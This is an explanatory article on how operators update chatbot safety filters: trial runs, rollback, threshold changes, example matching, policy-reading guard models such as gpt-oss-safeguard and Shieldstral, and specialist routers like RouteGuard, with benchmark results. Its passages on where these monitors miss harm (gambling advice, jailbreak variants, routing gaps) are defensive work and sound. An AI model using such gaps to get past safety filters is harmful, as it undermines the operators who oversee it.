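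DoorDash rejected an outside company's model after a trial of this kind, according to *SafeChat* (Pereira, 2025), an earlier article on the same system. For two weeks, DoorDash sent every image on its platform through the model, and staff reviewed the flagged images and a sample of the others. They found too many false positives to use the model, and DoorDash chose another with more detailed categories.

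DoorDash first ran its voice call detector on every call without taking automatic action, while people reviewed the flagged conversations and adjusted the categories and thresholds. It let the system end calls only once the results were accurate enough.

Even a short trial can reveal a problem that offline tests missed. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a monitor that looks for faulty output from an AI agent. Like a toxicity filter, it can raise false alarms. In offline tests, it caught all six faults and raised no false alarms on four good examples. On its first live run, it wrongly flagged star ratings from about ten sources because they were repetitive. The developers corrected the rule that day and added a regression test for it. The monitor then ran for 26 days without raising a flag.

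Those 26 days show that the false alarms had stopped, but not that the monitor would have caught a real fault.

### Going back to the old version

If a new version still causes trouble after release, the quickest remedy is usually to restore the previous one. This is simple with Sangfor's method because each version starts from the base model and doesn't depend on any other version. Ming and colleagues give this independence as a reason for not building on the live filter, since a bad update doesn't carry over into later versions. They don't describe Sangfor having to withdraw a released version.

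Rolling back is harder if each update builds on the last, as in AdaptiveGuard. An operator who discovers that the third of ten updates was bad has to return to the version from after the second update and repeat the last seven. That is only possible if the operator saved a copy after each update and kept the training examples.

An operator who returns to an old version of the filter has to restore its thresholds as well as its weights. If a threshold of 0.7 suited the old version and the operator lowered it to 0.4 for the new one, restoring only the old weights would produce many false alarms. The safest approach is to store the weights, thresholds, label definitions and actions together as one version.

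DoorDash also has a backup for its own classifier. If the servers fail, messages go to a slower, outside moderation service. A chatbot operator could keep the previous version of the filter running for the same purpose.

Rolling back also reopens the gap the update was meant to close. If Sangfor's gambling update had started blocking ordinary questions about personal finance, restoring the old version would have let gambling advice through again. With a multi-label tagger, the operator may not need to undo the whole update. If only the gambling label is causing false alarms, the operator can send the responses it flags to reviewers instead of blocking them, and leave the other labels as they are.

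## Can a filter be updated without retraining the whole model?

Even Sangfor's small guard model takes about 16 hours to update, and the old filter keeps making the same mistake until the new version is ready. An operator can try four quicker fixes: change a threshold, match new texts against stored examples, edit a written policy that a guard model reads, or add a small specialist model. Gambling advice, which Sangfor's filter often missed, is a useful test for all four.

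### Moving a threshold

Changing a threshold takes seconds, but it wouldn't have fixed the gambling problem. On Ming and colleagues' gambling test, the March version scored the 71 safe texts it flagged higher than the 205 harmful texts it missed. A threshold low enough to catch the missed texts would therefore still flag all 71 safe ones, and probably others.

If a multi-label tagger has no gambling label, the operator has to lower the threshold of another label to catch gambling content. In Iris, the closest label is probably illegal activities, and lowering its threshold would also cause false alarms in conversations about drugs, smuggling or tax.

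### Matching against stored examples

Reviewers who confirm a new harm usually have a few examples of it, so the operator can store these and flag anything similar. *Case as Judge* describes a detailed version of this method. Each stored case includes the original text, a label, the reason for the label and an embedding. The system computes the embedding from a structured summary of the text, which covers the topic and main claim and quotes the risky passages. When a new text arrives, the system finds the closest stored cases. A case can vote on the label only if its similarity to the new text reaches that case's own threshold.

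Suppose a chatbot tells a user how much to stake at baccarat. With invented numbers, the closest cases might be these:

| Stored case | Label | Similarity | Case's threshold | Votes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staking plan for roulette | harmful | 0.88 | 0.80 | yes |
| Working out odds for a horse race | harmful | 0.84 | 0.80 | yes |
| Warning about betting debts | safe | 0.81 | 0.75 | yes |
| Marking cards at poker | harmful | 0.78 | 0.85 | no |

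With a simple majority vote, the response counts as harmful by two votes to one. The library needs safe cases too, because a warning about gambling uses many of the same words as gambling advice.

*Embedding-based Retrieval in Multimodal Content Moderation* (2025) reports that TikTok uses a similar method alongside its ordinary classifiers, as a quick fix for sudden harmful trends. *Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues at Meta, 2024) gives a language model a library of examples to consult when classifying texts. The results suggest that accuracy improves as the library grows. An operator can also undo a mistake by deleting the bad example, which is much easier than removing its influence from a trained model.

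However, an operator can store an attack only after seeing it, and Ming and colleagues argue that these methods generalise poorly to variants. Thirty examples about poker and roulette might not match advice on rigging a football game. Similarity thresholds can also fail on new traffic, as they did in the earlier test on AI agents' replies. Matching is therefore most useful against near-copies, such as a jailbreak that many users paste from the same forum.

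### Editing a policy that a guard model reads

Some guard models take the policy as part of their input, so an operator can change the rules without collecting examples or retraining the model. OpenAI released two such models, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b and gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, in October 2025. A developer supplies a written policy and the text to check, which can be a request, a response or a whole chat. The model writes out its reasoning, then gives a verdict in the format the policy specifies. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts this with an ordinary classifier, which is not given the policy and must infer it from labelled examples.

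OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends that a policy contain instructions, definitions, criteria and examples. It suggests four to six short examples close to the line between harmful and safe, and advises against vague words such as "usually". For gambling, the criteria could copy Sangfor's description. An operator could write such a policy in an hour and edit it in minutes.

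A long taxonomy is harder to fit in the prompt. OpenAI's early tests suggest that policies of 400–600 tokens work best, although the model can handle about 10,000. If each of 14 labels took 300–600 tokens, the full policy would be 4,200–8,400 tokens long. OpenAI also found that each additional policy slightly reduces accuracy.

Shieldstral, which the French company Mistral released in August 2026, is much smaller, with 3 billion parameters. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) says it runs on a single graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory. Its input has three parts: an instruction that sets how strict to be, one yes-or-no question, and the text. For gambling, the question might be "Does this response help someone gamble?" The model computes raw scores for the answers "yes" and "no" and converts them into

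s = e^(z_yes) / (e^(z_yes) + e^(z_no))

This is a softmax, but it covers only two answers to one question, so a high score for gambling doesn't lower the score for fraud. But as with Llama Guard, scoring each label takes a separate run. The question comes before the text in the input, so the model has to process the text again each time.

In *Shieldstral*, Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026) trained their model to base its answer on the question as well as the text. They used a language model to rewrite safe texts so that each violated one category but not a closely related one. They then paired each text with a question about each category. The correct answer was "yes" to one and "no" to the other, so the model couldn't get both right just by detecting that the text was harmful.

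### How well do they follow unfamiliar policies?

Calvi and colleagues tested this with 52 narrow categories and broader ones that grouped them, all defined separately from the training categories. Shieldstral had an F1 of 91.3%, compared with 94.1% for gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. On a similar validation set, an early version of Shieldstral trained only on public data had an F1 of 61.1%, which rose to 84.4% with the rewritten texts.

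These are good results, but the harms were mostly familiar. Ten of the 12 broadest categories had counterparts in Shieldstral's training taxonomy, and gambling was not among the 52 narrow ones. The test therefore shows that the models can adapt to redrawn categories, which is easier than recognising a new kind of harm. Ming and colleagues didn't test either model on their gambling texts.

The scores also varied with how broad the category was. gpt-oss-safeguard-20b had an F1 of 90.1% for hate speech and 94.5% for discrimination, but 65.0% for "group attacks", the category that contains both. The contrasting examples for that category were attacks on individuals, so the model may have had trouble distinguishing attacks on groups from attacks on individuals.

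OpenAI's own test was stricter, because the model had to judge each text correctly under several policies at once. In OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025), the larger model got every policy right for 46.3% of texts and the smaller one for 43.6%. If there were ten policies and mistakes were independent, 46.3% would mean each verdict was right about 93% of the time. OpenAI doesn't say how many policies there were or whether they were new to the models.

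*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested longer policies on 1,000 conversations containing both requests and responses. Models had to list every rule that a conversation broke. The simplest policies had about 16 independent rules. The next set had about 29, including exceptions and conditions, and the last had about 33, written in invented terminology. The table shows how often each model's list was exactly right.

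| Policy | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | GPT-5.5, whole policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent rules | 38.6% | 46.5% | 54.0% |
| With exceptions and conditions | 2.0% | 42.3% | 35.3% |
| In invented terminology | 0.2% | 8.0% | 12.9% |

An exact match is a strict standard, and few real policies use invented terms. The fall from 38.6% to 2.0% is more worrying, because real policies do have exceptions. Sangfor's gambling policy, for instance, exempts texts that merely discuss gambling. Checking one rule at a time recovered most of the loss, but it would take about 29 runs per conversation. The researchers had also organised the relevant parts of the policy for each rule in advance, which made the task easier.

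A model may also ignore an edit that loosens the policy. *LPG* (2026) tested this on harmful examples by deleting only the rules that each one broke, so the correct verdict became "safe". DynaGuard-8B, a guard model designed to follow custom policies, switched to "safe" in 36% of cases. A small general-purpose model, Qwen3-4B, did so in 64%, or 82% with reasoning. If an operator deletes its gambling rule for a licensed casino's chatbot, the filter might therefore still block betting tips. Operators should test every edit on texts that should newly pass as well as texts that should newly fail.

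### What does a quick edit cost?

Policy-reading models are most attractive when a harm is new and the operator has few examples. OpenAI says its internal version, Safety Reasoner, lets it update policies faster than it could retrain a classifier. When OpenAI launches a new chatbot, it often starts with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns about the risks. The model's written reasoning can also help staff find ambiguous rules, although OpenAI warns that this reasoning may include rules that aren't in the policy.

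The model has to read the policy and the text every time, and some models also write at length before answering. In some of OpenAI's launches, safety reasoning took as much as 16% of total computation. The models' scores can also be a weakness. When Ovalle and colleagues limited false alarms, Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b caught far fewer harmful responses than Iris did.

OpenAI uses small classifiers to choose which texts the reasoning model checks, so the model runs on fewer of them. But a policy edit has no effect on texts that never reach the model. If Sangfor's March filter had chosen the texts, it would have missed about 57% of the harmful gambling ones, however good the new policy was. DoorDash had this problem with abbreviated abuse. For a new harm, the operator needs to send the reasoning model a broader selection, perhaps every response that mentions betting, along with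 a random sample of the rest.

### Adding a specialist

A specialist is a small model trained on one harm or a group of related harms. It runs alongside the old filter, whose weights don't change. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, a study from May 2026, tests one such system, RouteGuard. RouteGuard has five specialists with 0.6 billion parameters each, which cover AI agents' actions, cybersecurity, physical harm, non-violent misconduct and social risks.

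A separate model, the router, first selects which specialists will check each text. It may select several, or none, in which case the text counts as safe. Each selected specialist outputs a list of the labels it finds, or "none", and RouteGuard combines the lists.

The specialist can catch only what the router sends it. If a router passed on 90% of gambling advice and the specialist caught 95% of that, the system would catch about 86%. An operator could skip the router and run the specialist on every response, but this takes more computation and may raise more false alarms.

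The researchers tested RouteGuard on GuardZoo, a collection of 32,460 requests, conversations and records of AI agents' actions, with 15 harm labels. They trained it on part of the collection and used two of the nine source datasets only for testing. The table compares some of the models. The macro F1 figures cover only harmful texts.

| Model | Safe or unsafe: accuracy | Macro F1 | Macro F1, unseen sources |
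|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B, as released | 70.0% | 3.9% | |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, as released | 76.1% | 26.6% | |
| ShieldGemma-9B, as released | 63.7% | 40.8% | |
| Llama Guard 3 8B, retrained | 88.2% | 68.8% | 28.9% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, retrained | 89.0% | 70.5% | 19.2% |
| RouteGuard-8B | 89.2% | 71.0% | 30.4% |

RouteGuard barely beat the best single model on familiar sources. On unseen sources, its macro F1 was 1.5 points above Llama Guard's, but both performed poorly. Random differences between training runs could plausibly explain gaps this small.

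### Why did Llama Guard score 3.9%?

Llama Guard 3 8B distinguished safe texts from unsafe ones 70% of the time, but its macro F1 across 15 labels was only 3.9%. A model would get that average with an F1 of 58% on one label and zero on the other 14.

Nearly all of Llama Guard's loss in macro F1 came from giving the wrong labels to texts it had correctly flagged as unsafe. The published accuracy and F1, together with the make-up of the collection, imply that it flagged at least about 55% of the unsafe texts. If it had also labelled all of those correctly, and caught a similar share of each harm, its macro F1 would have been around 70%, so missed harm can't explain the loss.

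Llama Guard probably scored poorly on GuardZoo's labels before retraining mainly because it was built around different categories. GuardZoo includes unusual ones, such as agent safety and controversial topics. Retraining Llama Guard on these labels raised its macro F1 by 65 points, but its F1 for detecting unsafe texts by only about 21. ShieldGemma, which can take a policy in its input, scored far higher on the labels without retraining, even though it was worse at separating safe texts from unsafe ones.

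The 65 points are an upper limit on the effect of the mismatch, because retraining also taught Llama Guard what GuardZoo's texts are like and how its annotators judge difficult cases. Mapping Llama Guard's categories to the closest GuardZoo labels before scoring would give a better estimate. Until someone does that, the 3.9% is weak evidence of whether the model can tell one harm from another.

### Can specialists handle new threats?

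The study also added the five groups of harms one at a time. For each new group, the researchers trained a new specialist, left the old ones unchanged and updated the router with 20% of the data from all groups so far. They compared this with single models trained on each group in turn. The single models became worse at naming harms, while RouteGuard held up better.

This comparison favours RouteGuard, because its router was trained on old examples during each update and the single models apparently weren't. The results on familiar sources suggest that a single model retrained on everything would have done about as well. The specialists' advantage is that an operator doesn't have to retrain everything, although the router can still start sending old harms to the wrong specialist.

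Specialists helped most with harms that don't resemble ordinary chat. For the labels on AI agents' actions, a specialist had a macro F1 of 94.4%, compared with 80.6% for a single model of the same size. For non-violent misconduct, the specialist was slightly worse (81.5% versus 82.6%). Gambling advice is closer to non-violent misconduct, so a gambling specialist may not be much more accurate than a retrained filter.

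Adding a specialist label to a multi-label tagger takes less training than building a separate specialist model. An operator could freeze Iris and train only a fifteenth set of weights, for gambling, on its existing hidden vectors. The other 14 scores would not change. The new score would work only if those vectors already distinguish gambling advice from a warning about gambling, which the operator could check with a few hundred labelled examples.

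### Choosing a fix

The best first step depends on why the filter failed and how many examples the operator has.

| Failure | First fix to try |
|---|---|
| Missed responses score just below the threshold | Lower the threshold |
| Users keep pasting near-copies of one jailbreak | Store examples of it |
| A rule changes, or a new harm has few examples | Edit a written policy |
| A distinctive new harm has thousands of examples | Train a specialist |

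Retraining is still necessary when a harm takes many forms and the filter has to check all traffic using little compute. Gambling advice is one example, and retraining solved the problem for Sangfor. An operator could use a written policy to find likely cases on the first day, have people check them, and retrain with the confirmed examples. Retraining is also necessary when a change makes many old labels wrong.

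Temporary fixes can pile up if nobody removes them, and their false alarms add up just as those of separate labels do. After retraining, the operator should test the new filter with each temporary fix switched off and keep only the fixes that catch harm the new filter misses.
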